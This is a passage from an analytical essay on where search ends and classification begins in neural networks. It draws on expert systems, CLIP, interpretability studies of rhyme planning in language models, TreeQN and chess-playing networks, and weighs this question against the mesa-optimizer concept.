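The segmentation example suggests that it is better to count only candidates that a process represents and scores individually. The network never scores a whole labelling, so its output counts as many separate choices of 4.39 bits each rather than one choice of 1.15 million bits. The network computes about 5.5 million logits, but each is compared only with the other 20 at the same pixel, so they do not form one large set of candidates.

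This correction undervalues efficient searches, which avoid looking at most of their space. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, a program can check the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat. It selects one entry in a million, or 20 bits, after looking at about 20 entries. Counting only the entries it looked at gives 4.3 bits. People also often narrow down a space without listing its elements. *Searching for Search* gives the example of a chess player who looks for threats, since any successful plan has to deal with them. Spotting one threat can rule out many plans that the player never considers individually.

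The correction also does not exclude the largest classifiers. Gemma 3 computes a separate logit for each of the 262,000 tokens in its vocabulary every time it produces a token. In the networks of Ullah and colleagues, groups of related labels share features, but each label has its own weights and logit.

A programmer can even add candidates that do nothing. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* notes that the official configuration of Qwen 3.6 pads the vocabulary to 248,320 entries, 276 more than its tokenizer has tokens. Someone could similarly give the cat-or-dog network a million dummy classes, each with weights of 0 and a bias of −1,000. Each dummy would have its own row and logit but would never win. The network's choice would go from 1 bit to 20 without any change in its answers. A rule against counting classes that never win would exclude the dummies but not a language model's ordinary tokens.

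No minimum number of candidates correctly separates search from classification. A planner that writes out and scores a million complete plans has fewer candidates (20 bits) than the classifier with 8.6 million labels (23 bits), so any minimum high enough to exclude that classifier also excludes the planner.

Some extreme classifiers would fall below such a minimum because they score only a shortlist of labels. According to Ullah and colleagues, earlier methods typically avoided scoring every label by generating a limited set of candidates for each input and then ranking those. If such a system shortlists 100 labels, its final choice is 6.6 bits instead of 23. The system comes closer to generating candidates than a classifier that scores every label, even though it scores far fewer of them.

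## Requiring candidates that are not fixed in advance

Another way to repair the generate-and-evaluate definition is to require candidates that are not fixed in advance. A classifier for "cat", "dog" and "truck" has the same three candidates for every photograph, so one might conclude that it evaluates candidates but does not generate them.

### Selecting and constructing

This intuition has a precedent in research on expert systems, programs that encode specialists' knowledge. In *Heuristic Classification*, William Clancey (1985) analysed a dozen of them and distinguished programs that select a solution from programs that construct one. The medical program MYCIN identified bacteria by matching features of a laboratory culture, such as the organism's shape, against a hierarchy of known bacteria. Clancey considered it essential to classification that the program "selects from a set of pre-enumerated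 solutions". The program considers only the solutions in that set, even though the right one may be missing. Because evidence can be uncertain, its output may be a ranked list, much like a classifier's probabilities.

ABEL, another medical program, dealt with patients who had several interacting diseases, where one disease might mask the effects of another. There are too many combinations to list beforehand, so ABEL assembled a separate network of causes for each patient. One system can also both select and construct solutions. MYCIN picked the organism from a list, but its therapy program generated combinations of drugs. Clancey illustrated the difference with GRUNDY, a program that selected books for readers and would have had to write a new book to construct a solution.

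Clancey considered the objection that every program constructs something, since it builds a chain of inferences to reach its answer. He replied that if the chain only leads to an answer already on the list, the program is still selecting. The same reply applies to a neural network. Each layer of an image classifier computes a new hidden vector for every photograph, but the last layer can only select one of the existing classes.

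Under Clancey's distinction, the classifier therefore selects solutions rather than constructing them. It may still search, because Clancey also wrote of "hierarchical search in the set of fixed solutions". Clancey (1986) described MYCIN's strategy as exhaustive refinement, which was sufficient for the small set of diseases it covered. He also thought that experience can turn construction into selection. For example, an engineer may remember a design that they once had to work out. The design is the same both times, so the distinction depends on how a process gets its candidates.

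"Not fixed in advance" could mean that the set of candidates changes with the input, that the process assembles its candidates from parts, or that a network internally represents options other than its output classes.

### A set that changes with the input

CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, can take its class names from the user when it runs. One network turns the photograph into a vector, and another turns a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into a vector of the same length. CLIP scales all the vectors to length 1, takes the dot product of the photograph with each phrase, and picks the phrase with the highest result. Suppose the photograph's vector is (0.8, 0.6):

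| Phrase | Vector | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| A photo of a dog | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |
| A photo of a truck | (0, 1) | 0.60 |
| A photo of a fox | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |

If the user types only the first two phrases, the answer is "dog". Adding the third changes it to "fox" without further training. The candidates vary, but CLIP still only compares vectors. The phrase vectors play the same role as the rows of W in an ordinary classifier, except that a second network computes them from text. If a user typed the same three phrases for every photograph, an engineer could store the three vectors and remove the text network, leaving an ordinary classifier that gives identical answers. It would be strange if storing the vectors stopped the system from searching. Whether similarity to a phrase is a real evaluation is a separate issue.

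One could object that the user supplied CLIP's candidates, and require the system to vary the set itself. This stricter rule would exclude the cat-or-dog network, but it would still count every attention head in a language model as performing search, since a head's set of candidates grows with each token and the network computes the vectors that the head compares. It would also count the extreme classifiers that shortlist 100 labels for each input.

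The requirement also excludes some obvious searches. Someone who has forgotten the code to a three-dial padlock can search for it by trying all 1,000 codes in order, from 000 to 999. The requirement excludes this search because the codes are the same for every such padlock, and anyone could list them before touching the lock. Sourbut's scheme allows fixed sets too, such as the hard-coded proposals of reinforcement-learning agents.

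### Candidates assembled from parts

The padlock codes are at least built from parts, since each combines three digits. Planning programs also build their candidates from parts. Suppose a program plans ten steps through a maze and can move north, east, south or west at each step. It has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible plans, all built from four moves. Those moves are as fixed as a classifier's classes, so the requirement would exclude this program if it applied to moves. It would also exclude tree search in chess, because the rules fix how the pieces move. The requirement must therefore apply to whole candidates.

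Even whole plans are fixed in one sense, because the four moves and the limit of ten steps determine all 1,048,576 of them before the program sees the maze. The program differs from a classifier in that it produces each plan as needed instead of containing a list of them. Clancey's term "pre-enumerated" describes this difference better than "fixed".

On this reading, someone who turns the dials from 000 to 999 generates codes and so meets the requirement. If that person instead prints all 1,000 codes and tries them in the same order, the padlock opens after the same number of attempts, but every code now comes from a pre-enumerated list. A programmer with enough storage could likewise save every ten-step plan in a file and have the program test each against the maze. Hardly anyone would deny that both are still searches.

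The requirement also admits the segmentation network, because nobody stored its 21^262144 possible labellings of an image. Clancey's account of construction offers a reason to exclude it. A constructive program needs somewhere to keep a partly assembled solution, and knowledge of how the parts fit together. HASP, which interpreted ocean surveillance signals, could attach a new line segment to an earlier line if it had detected that line within the previous thirty minutes. Each step extended its model of where a particular vessel was. The segmentation network's argmaxes have no comparable rule linking one pixel's label to the next.

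A language model fits parts together, because each token depends on the tokens before it. If the software always takes the most probable token, the model can construct a sentence that nobody has written, but it produces only that sentence and need not compare it with any other. At the level of whole sentences, this is what Sourbut calls a reaction. Construction can therefore happen without search, and the printed padlock codes are an example of the reverse.

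### Options that are not output classes

A model that writes only one sentence might still weigh alternatives internally. *Searching for Search* points out that the candidates in a learned search may be drawn from the network's own concepts, which need not resemble its outputs. A researcher who looks only for complete solutions could miss them. On this view, a network searches only if it represents options other than the classes in its last layer. For a language model, which chooses among next tokens, one such option would be a word that might end the current line of a poem several tokens later.

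In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for such words in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model. They trained an auxiliary network to break the model's activity into *features*, patterns that each respond to roughly one concept, and traced how the features affected one another. In the main example, described in *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), the model was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

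The researchers found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The comparison with a starving animal disappeared too, so the intervention changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme. Inserting a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", could also produce a line that ended in "green".

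*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that Haiku followed an inserted word in 70% of 25 poems, and that the researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. The second figure better indicates how often the model plans unaided, though it may be too low because the auxiliary network can miss features.

The Anthropic researchers also studied a medical question in which the options differ more clearly from the outputs, because the alternatives inside the network are diagnoses and the possible outputs are symptoms. In the prompt, a pregnant patient has high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and the model has to name one other symptom to check. Its output was "visual disturbances". It had activated features for preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy that wasn't named in the prompt, and for disorders of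 the bile ducts and gallbladder. Suppressing the preeclampsia features changed the output to decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

This is only one case, but it resembles what MYCIN did and is a good example of options that are not output classes. Ordinary classifiers may also have such options. Suppose a network labels photographs "indoors" or "outdoors", and its middle layers have learned to recognise kitchens and offices. An ambiguous photograph could partly activate both, and suppressing either might change the network's confidence. "Kitchen" and "office" would then be internal alternatives that the network never outputs. If representing them were enough for search, this classifier would search.

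### How far the rhyme results extend

Maar and colleagues tested 23 openly available language models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, using a simpler method that needs no auxiliary network. To turn a rhyme with "pain" into a rhyme with "sick", for example, they subtracted the model's average activity on lines ending in the first sound from its average activity on lines ending in the second. They then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activity at a single token. This changed the rhyme in every model when the token was the last word of the first line, but had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B when it was the newline.

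The position matters because the last word of the first line carries the rhyme sound whether or not the model plans. If altering that word changes the model's rhyme, the model may just be attending to it when the second line is nearly finished. A newline has no sound of its own, so an effect there is better evidence that the model has prepared something for the next line.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that a model can have information about the rhyme at the newline without using it. They trained *probes*, small softmax classifiers that read a hidden vector, to predict the word that would end the second line. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested, the probes did well at the newline. Ma and Rui then ran each model on a first line with a different rhyme and copied the hidden vector at its newline into the original run. In Gemma 3 27B, copying the vector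 from the best layer produced the new rhyme 63% of the time. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, it had almost no effect.

Jacopin's experiments used two smaller models and a different position. In one experiment, Gemma 2 2B received a four-line poem missing only its last word. Inserting a feature for "around" at the final token raised the probability of that word from about 0.00000005 to 0.46, while inserting it at other positions had almost no effect. Jacopin at first treated this as a replication of the planning result, but a July 2026 correction reported that the same intervention at the newline has no effect in these models. The final token comes directly before the missing word, so "around" was one of the model's ordinary next-token classes when the intervention took effect.

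| Model | Effect of intervening at the newline | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Inserted word succeeded in 70% of 25 poems | Anthropic researchers |
| Gemma 3 27B | New rhyme in up to 63% of completions | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma 2 9B | Pronounced, though weaker than at the last word | Maar and colleagues |
| Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B | Almost none | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | None | Jacopin |

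*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes how Qwen3 models rhyme without much planning. As a model nears the end of the second line, features that mark this position direct its attention back to the end of the first line. The model retrieves the rhyme sound from there and uses it to choose a word. Altering the sound features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models. But the words the models wrote before the new rhyme didn't make that rhyme any easier to reach.

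Maar and colleagues found more evidence that those intermediate words contribute to the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had models complete the remaining text. All 23 models, including Qwen3 models, produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance. Differences between the two tests could explain the different results. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and measured the new rhyme while still altering the sound features, which could hide a small contribution from the intermediate words. An above-chance result is also easier to get than evidence that a line prepares for a particular rhyme.

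### Represented or compared

Both papers define planning without requiring alternatives. Roughly, a model plans if it represents a later word in advance and this representation causes it to produce the word and write a suitable lead-up. In one of Hanna and Ameisen's tests, the prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is". Qwen3 14B already represents "accountant" at "is", which helps it choose "an" over "a". Suppressing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. This is evidence of planning in their sense, but a model could do the same with "accountant" as its only candidate.

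The Haiku experiment is more relevant to search because "rabbit" and "habit" were active together. But there are at least two possible explanations for why suppressing "rabbit" favoured "habit". The model may have compared the two words at the newline and planned the line around the winner. Or it may have kept both, with each making its own ending and a suitable lead-up more likely. In the second case, the only comparison would be the usual one between next tokens in the last layer. Both explanations predict the same result, so the intervention isn't evidence for one over the other.

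A separate score for each word, such as an estimate of how good a line ending in that word could be, would be better evidence. Researchers could then change the score without changing the word's representation and see whether the model chose a different ending. The interventions on Haiku instead changed the strength of the word representations themselves.

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) call a planner *branch-aware* if it keeps several possible futures open and compares them before committing to one. They compressed the hidden states of language models into a small set of codes and measured how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another. The models preserved information about correct continuations that they did not produce. This is evidence that the models keep alternatives open, but not that they compare them. For example,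 when a prompt contains a map with two good routes, a model that only stored the map would also have information about the route it didn't take.

More recent tools make internal options easier to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. In an example from Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the text indicates that Claude Opus 4.6 plans to end a line with "rabbit" before writing it. But a description of a planned word still doesn't show whether the model rejected another one.

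Jacopin uses the word "search" for what happens inside the two small models. In Llama 3.2 1B, rhyme words become detectable in the middle layers and fade before the output, which Jacopin interprets as search without commitment. This interpretation is a hypothesis based on comparing two models, and words could appear and fade this way without the network ranking them.

Changing the strengths of "rabbit" and "habit" changes the outcome, so one could argue that these strengths are scores. But changing the logits for "cat" and "dog" also changes the classifier's output. If this is enough to show that Haiku searches for a rhyme, it is also enough to show that the classifier searches, unless it matters where the candidates come from. The example of the printed padlock codes suggests that it doesn't matter.

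## Requiring that the scoring and selecting be learned

Hubinger and colleagues were interested in search that arises in training, so one could require that training, rather than a programmer, produce the search. The simplest version of this requirement is that the evaluator be learned. A classifier meets it easily, because training sets the weights in W that produce the logits.

The same requirement excludes a standard example of search. Suppose a chess program looks four moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with a formula its programmers wrote: 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. This program has no learned parts, so it would not count as searching. If a training procedure then chose the same five numbers, the program would count as searching. Both versions run the same algorithm, so the 2019 definition would treat them alike.

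### What the designers supplied

A better version of the requirement is that the structure of the process must be learned. In a classifier, engineers choose the list of classes and add the argmax before training starts, and training only changes the scores.

Sourbut drew this distinction between *hard-coded* and *learned* deliberation. In all his examples of deliberating AI systems, designers had put together the steps of proposing, promoting and acting. He thought it unclear whether any AI system of the time had learned to deliberate. His examples include value-based agents such as the deep Q-network (DQN). The last layer of a DQN has one output for each available action, which estimates the future reward from taking that action, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. The designers fix the list of actions and the rule for choosing among them, and training supplies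 the evaluation, as in a classifier.

Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *TreeQN and ATreeC*, replaced the last layers of a DQN with a small tree search. TreeQN, the example that Hubinger and colleagues later used, works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the current screen of a game into a vector.
2. For each action, a learned transition function predicts the vector of the next state, and a learned reward function predicts the immediate reward. The network applies the same functions to each predicted state, down to a fixed depth. With four actions and a depth of two, this gives 4 + 16 = 20 predicted states.
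3. A learned value function scores the predicted states.
4. The network passes these values back up the tree, adding the predicted rewards, until it has one estimate for each action.

An ordinary tree search passes the highest value at each branching point up the tree. TreeQN instead passes up an average weighted by softmax, so if two actions have values of 2 and 1, the result is 1.73. Farquhar and colleagues chose the average because a hard maximum would let training adjust only the parameters used along the best path. Letting training decide how sharply the softmax favours the best action made no difference to the results, so they fixed the sharpness.

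Hubinger and colleagues called TreeQN "an optimizer by design". They also imagined a DQN learning a similar algorithm in its ordinary layers, and thought that a DQN trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn one. If a DQN learned to compute the same tree as TreeQN, with the same numbers, the requirement would count the DQN as searching but not TreeQN. It therefore separates learned search from built-in search, rather than search from non-search.

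| System | Candidates | Scoring | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Built in | Learned | Built in |
| DQN | Built in | Learned | Built in |
| TreeQN | Built-in tree of actions, learned predictions of states | Learned | Built in |
| Chess program with a hand-written formula | Built in | Built in | Built in |

The distinction is still useful for safety, because developers who build in a search know where it happens. Hubinger and colleagues suggested hard-coding a strong optimization procedure and learning only the objective. This might make it less useful for the model to develop its own search, and developers could train the objective directly. They warned that the learned objective could still be wrong in situations unlike those in training.

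An argmax classifier also combines a fixed selection procedure with a learned objective. Hubinger and colleagues reserved "mesa-optimizer" for cases where training *finds* an optimizer, and gradient descent finds the classifier's logits but not its argmax. One can therefore deny that a classifier is a mesa-optimizer. This only partly answers the triviality objection, because it leaves open whether the classifier is an optimizer.

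Building in the structure also doesn't guarantee that the learned parts will play their intended roles. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that TreeQN's predicted states are only weakly tied to the real environment, so one can also see it as a DQN with an unusual arrangement of layers. Training TreeQN to predict rewards accurately improved its performance, but their method for training it to predict states accurately did not.

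### What a learned maximum looks like

A network can also learn to select. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and a single attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.9%.

The networks treat each number as an arbitrary token, so they had to learn which numbers are larger. After training, increasing a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24 on average, which softmax turns into about 3.4 times as much attention. For the input 12, 11, 10, 5, the head gives about 73% of its attention to 12, 21% to 11, 6% to 10 and almost none to 5. It copies the numbers into the output in these proportions, so 12 gets the highest logit.

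Training produced the ordering and the copying, but the designers supplied the softmax and the argmax over the 64 output logits. A strict requirement that training produce the whole selection would exclude these networks. It might exclude every network, since a learned circuit always consists of operations that the architecture provides. This is true even of the winner-take-all circuit learned by a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The requirement makes more sense if it concerns how training has arranged these operations.

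A maximum built from softmax also becomes less reliable as the number of candidates grows. Suppose the best item's attention score is 5 higher than the others, which are all equal. With 16 items it receives 91% of the attention, but with 4,096 items it receives only 3.5%, because the small weights of the others add up. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if all scores lie between m and M, no item among n can receive more than exp(M − m)/n of the attention, so the best item's share must eventually shrink as n grows.

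*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) tests networks on a task in which each item has a class and a priority, and the network must output the class of the item with the highest priority. A published softmax network was right on 22.6% of sets with 4,096 items. A new attention layer, trained on sets of 5 to 16 items, was right at least 99.95% of the time, even with 16,384 items. This layer compares priorities internally and makes a hard selection when it runs. A version that made a soft selection instead got only 42% right at 4,096 items, so the comparison alone was not enough. The improvement came from building in more of the selection, so requiring learned selection would favour the less reliable network.

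### Mallen's test of internal search

Mallen, who had reduced search to scoring candidates and taking the argmax, tested whether language models could do this themselves, with and without writing out their reasoning. A typical problem looked like this:

- A. (2, [3, 2, 1])
- B. (0, [2, 1, 3])
- C. (1, [2, 3, 1])

The first number in each pair gives a position in the list, counting from 0. The model has to look up the digit at that position and choose the pair with the largest digit. Here the digits are 1, 2 and 3, so the answer is C.

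Mallen gave such problems to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, two OpenAI models now several generations old, in three settings. In the first, the model could explain its reasoning before answering. In the second, it read the question before the list and had to answer with a single letter, so it could look up the digits for each pair as it read that pair. In the third, the list came before the question. The model was unlikely to look up the digits before it knew the question, so it had to do all the computation in the last few token positions.

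| Setting | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Best results | Best results |
| Question before list, letter only | Failed | Succeeded to some extent |
| List before question, letter only | Failed | Failed |

In one sense, the models performed an argmax even when they failed, because the last layer gave a logit to each of the letters A, B and C. Mallen wanted to know whether the models had first compared the digits internally. The experiment therefore relied on a distinction between built-in and learned selection that its definition of search didn't include.

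Mallen ran the experiment in a day, with little prompt tuning, and emphasized that it provided only weak evidence. GPT-4-turbo also did nearly as badly in the third setting when it had to look up the digit in just one pair, so the difficulty may have been in scoring even a single candidate. The test measured only the models' answers, so even correct ones would not have shown how the models reached them.

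### One scoring circuit or many

Mallen also gave a theoretical reason to expect the third setting to be harder, crediting it to Fabien Roger. At a single token position, a transformer runs its activations through each layer once, so to score N candidates in parallel there, it needs N copies of the scoring circuit in its weights. If the candidates are at different positions, one copy is enough, since a transformer applies the same weights at every position.

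A classifier has something like these copies, because W contains a separate row for each class. This is practical because each score takes only one dot product. If scoring a plan took a circuit of 10 million weights, scoring 1,000 plans at one position would take 10 billion weights. The argument therefore suggests that training will rarely produce this kind of search when evaluating each candidate takes a large circuit. It doesn't settle whether search requires one evaluator shared by all candidates.

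Attention can get around the argument when scoring is simple. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama-70B finds items of a given kind in a list, such as fruit. When the question comes after the list, certain attention heads form a query vector at the end of the prompt that represents "is this a fruit?". Each head compares this vector with information stored at every item, so it scores the whole list from one position without a copy of the circuit for each item.

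To test this, they took the query vectors from a prompt about fruit and inserted them into a prompt that asked for a vehicle in a different list. The model chose the fruit in the new list 86% of the time. Disabling the 79 heads involved, fewer than 2% of the total, reduced accuracy from 100% to 22.5% on problems the model normally solved. Disabling 79 random heads had almost no effect.

When the question came first, as in Mallen's second setting, the model mainly used another method, checking each item as it read it and storing a mark on the one that matched. When Sharma and colleagues transferred such a mark to an item that answered neither of the experiment's two questions, the model chose that item.

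These tasks are easier than Mallen's. The model can represent an apple as a fruit before it knows the question, whereas the digit lookup requires more computation on each pair. The heads also did poorly at finding rhyming words, so they probably don't explain how models choose between "rabbit" and "habit".

Sharma and colleagues also turned one of these heads into a classifier without further training. They collected its query vectors for 16 categories and assigned each word to the category whose vector matched it best. The head finds a fruit by comparing many items with one query, and it classifies a word by comparing that word with many queries, which play the same role as the rows of W. If finding the fruit counts as search because the selection was learned, then learned search can be about as simple as classification.

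### Later tests without written reasoning

A model in Mallen's third setting could in principle spread the work over later tokens unrelated to the candidates. It would then have to assign a candidate to each position, which Mallen considered another obstacle. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) notes that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from meaningless filler tokens before the answer, but warns against extrapolating this to larger models. Newer models do benefit. Without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 45% of a set of fairly easy competition mathematics problems, and 51% when the prompt included filler such as the numbers from 1 to 300. This suggests that it can use irrelevant positions for extra computation, though not necessarily to score candidates.

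In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested models on a choice that requires looking several steps ahead. They described a graph in which several branches of equal length start from one node, and named the end of one branch as the target. The model had to give the first node on the way to the target, without writing anything else. The nodes next to the starting node all look alike, so a model can do better than guessing only by tracing connections through the graph.

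A small transformer trained from scratch managed branches of up to three steps, and GPT-4o managed five after additional training on the task. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, reached seven after seeing a few examples in its prompt. These figures use a lenient standard, because a model only had to do detectably better than chance with at least one of the branch counts tested. A model trained to write out its reasoning could solve graphs with twenty steps.

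Part of the difficulty is that the model has to learn the method during training. Models trained only on six-step graphs never did better than guessing, but some trained on shorter ones could handle up to eight steps. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead because their training included both easy and hard graphs.

Larger models coped much better with more branches, but only slightly better with longer ones. The number of candidates was therefore not the main obstacle, contrary to what the argument about copies might suggest. When the small transformer solved graphs with three or more branches, its attention followed the path from the target back to the start, which may explain this result. A network that works this way can choose the correct branch out of ten without scoring the other nine.

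## Requiring one evaluator that assesses what each candidate leads to

The argument about copies of a scoring circuit treats each row of W as a separate scorer, so a classifier with three classes has three scorers. A chess program uses the same scoring procedure for every position it reaches. A definition of search could therefore require a single evaluator for all candidates. If that is too weak, the definition could also specify what the evaluator has to measure, or require that the evaluator's goal can change.

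### One scorer for every class

A classifier meets the basic requirement as soon as we write its last layer differently. Let s(h, w) = w · h be a function that takes two vectors and returns their dot product. In the three-class example with h = (2, 1), the logits are

- cat: s(h, (1, 0.5)) = 2.5
- dog: s(h, (0.5, 1)) = 2
- truck: s(h, (−1, 1)) = −1

The classifier computes every logit with the same function, the dot product s, and changes only the class vector wₖ. If the layer has biases, we can append each bias to its class vector and a 1 to h, and the dot product still gives the logit. So zₖ = s(h, wₖ) for every class k, and the classifier has one evaluator.

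The same rewriting turns any collection of scorers into one evaluator, so requiring "one evaluator" excludes nothing if the condition is purely formal. Suppose three unrelated programs f₁, f₂ and f₃ each score one candidate. We can define F(x, k) = fₖ(x), which runs program fₖ on x, and call F the shared evaluator.

The main difference between the classifier and the chess program is where the learned information is. A description of a chess position only lists where the pieces are, and the evaluator contains the information needed to tell good positions from bad ones. In the classifier's last layer, everything specific to trucks is in the vector (−1, 1), and the dot product contains no learned numbers.

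This suggests testing whether the evaluator works on candidates that were absent from training. To add "fox" to the classifier, engineers must first train a vector for it, even though the dot product works with any vector. A chess evaluator can score a position that has never occurred before, because the notation for positions can already represent it. The test therefore excludes ordinary classifiers but not CLIP, which computes a class vector from any phrase the user types. CLIP only measures how well a phrase fits a picture, so excluding it requires a condition on what the evaluator measures.

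### Scores that depend on consequences

Ivan Vendrov described search as "enumerating possible actions and evaluating their consequences", a phrase that John Wentworth discusses in *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022). The logit for "cat" does not evaluate consequences. Suppose a household connects the cat-or-dog network to a cat flap, so that the answer "cat" opens it. Adding the flap does not change the logits for a given photograph, because nothing in the network represents what happens after it answers. In contrast, the railway ministry's scores for its two routes depend on what would happen if each were built.

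Requiring scores to depend on predicted consequences excludes image classifiers and CLIP. The requirement also fits the original worry about mesa-optimizers, which was about systems that choose actions for their effects.

But many ordinary searches fail this requirement too. Someone trying padlock codes in order doesn't predict what each code will do, but sets it and pulls to find out. We could allow observed consequences as well as predicted ones, but that would still exclude a program that looks for a whole number x such that x² + x = 156. It tries 10, 11 and 12, gets 110, 132 and 156, and stops. The program checks a property of each number, and choosing 12 has no effect on anything it models or is designed to affect. Searching for a name in a list is similar.

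If 156 counts as the "consequence" of putting 12 into the formula, then 2.5 counts as the consequence of putting the vector for "cat" into the dot product, and the classifier again meets the requirement.

Sourbut declined to add this condition. In a comment on Wentworth's post, he wrote that by search he generally means an algorithm that weighs proposals, and that fully evaluating consequences with a model would be only one example. The condition is more plausible as a definition of *planning*, or of the kind of search that matters for safety, than of search in general.

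The requirement is also ambiguous. It could mean that the score is about a consequence, as a forecast is, or that a process computes the score from a representation of the consequence. A study of chess-playing networks separates the two.

### Three ways to choose a chess move

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, asked whether a transformer could play strong chess without explicit search. They collected positions from games on Lichess, an online chess site, and labelled them with Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that uses tree search. They trained networks to make three kinds of prediction and built a *policy*, a rule for choosing moves, from each kind. Below, s is the current position, a is a legal move and T(s, a) is the position after that move.

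- **Behavioural cloning:** the network predicts which move Stockfish would choose, and the policy plays the most probable one: argmax P(a | s).
- **Action-value prediction:** the network predicts the player's chance of winning after a given move, and the policy plays the move with the highest prediction: argmax Q(s, a).
- **State-value prediction:** the network predicts the chance of winning for whoever is to move in a given position. A program makes each legal move in turn, which gives positions where it is the opponent's turn, and the policy plays the move that leaves the opponent worst off: argmin V(T(s, a)).

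The cloning policy is an argmax classifier. Its network has 1,968 output classes, one for every move that can occur in chess. The program considers only the moves legal in the current position.

The value networks are also classifiers, but the program uses them to score one candidate move at a time. They divide the range of possible winning chances, from 0% to 100%, into bins (128 in the main experiments) and output a probability for each bin. The program then averages the bins' values, weighted by these probabilities. For example, with three bins at 25%, 50% and 75%, probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give a predicted winning chance of 57.5%. The program repeats this calculation for every legal move before comparing the scores.

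Running the network once per move means its weights don't need to contain many copies of the evaluator. But the comparison then happens outside the network, in code that the researchers wrote, so the process isn't learned search.

In the main comparison, all three used networks with 9 million parameters, trained on a million games. The table also gives differences in *Elo*, the standard chess rating, with the cloning policy set at zero. A 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64%, counting a draw as half a win, and a 250-point lead to about 81%.

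| Policy | Puzzles solved | Training examples | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable move | 65.7% | 55 million | 0 | 0 |
| Score for each move | 83.3% | 1.6 billion | +492 | +252 |
| Score for the position after each move | 77.5% | 55 million | +257 | +264 |

The action-value policy performed best, but its network had about 30 times as much training data, because each position supplies one example for every legal move. When Ruoss and colleagues gave all three networks 40 million examples, the difference between the two value policies disappeared, and both still outperformed the cloning policy.

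That gap is not clear evidence for looking ahead either. Ruoss and colleagues suspected that the cloning network did worse mainly because its labels contained less information, giving only Stockfish's best move and not how good the other moves were. They expected training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves to largely close the gap. The action-value policy also had the same advantage as the state-value policy without making a move on the board.

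With less data, looking at the next position can even hurt. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, trained the same three kinds of policy on smaller sets of games:

| Policy | Elo, 10,000 games | Puzzles, 10,000 games | Elo, 100,000 games | Puzzles, 100,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable move | 1075 | 4.0% | 1467 | 20.8% |
| Score for each move | 1294 | 12.7% | 1521 | 24.3% |
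| Score for the position after each move | 1028 | 12.2% | 1078 | 17.4% |

With 100,000 games, the state-value policy was nearly 400 points weaker than the classifier. With 10,000, it solved three times as many puzzles but was still slightly weaker in games. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) reports a similar split between puzzle and game performance in a much stronger network. Training that network on puzzles alone produced the paper's largest gains in puzzle accuracy but lowered its playing strength by roughly 260 Elo points. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor guide to playing strength, and neither measure shows whether a policy searches.

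### Whether looking one move ahead is search

Ruoss and colleagues described all three policies as playing without explicit search. Ye and colleagues disagreed about the two value policies, which they explained one can see as "depth-one search". In the search column of their results table, they ticked both value policies but not the cloning policy.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, sets yet another boundary for search. It describes choosing actions by the values of the resulting states as a one-step search. An agent that has action values doesn't need even this search, because the action-value function in effect stores the results of all the one-step searches.

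| Policy | Ruoss and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | *Finite Markov Decision Processes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable move | No search | No search | Not discussed |
| Score for each move | No search | Depth-one search | No search needed |
| Score for the position after each move | No search | Depth-one search | One-step search |

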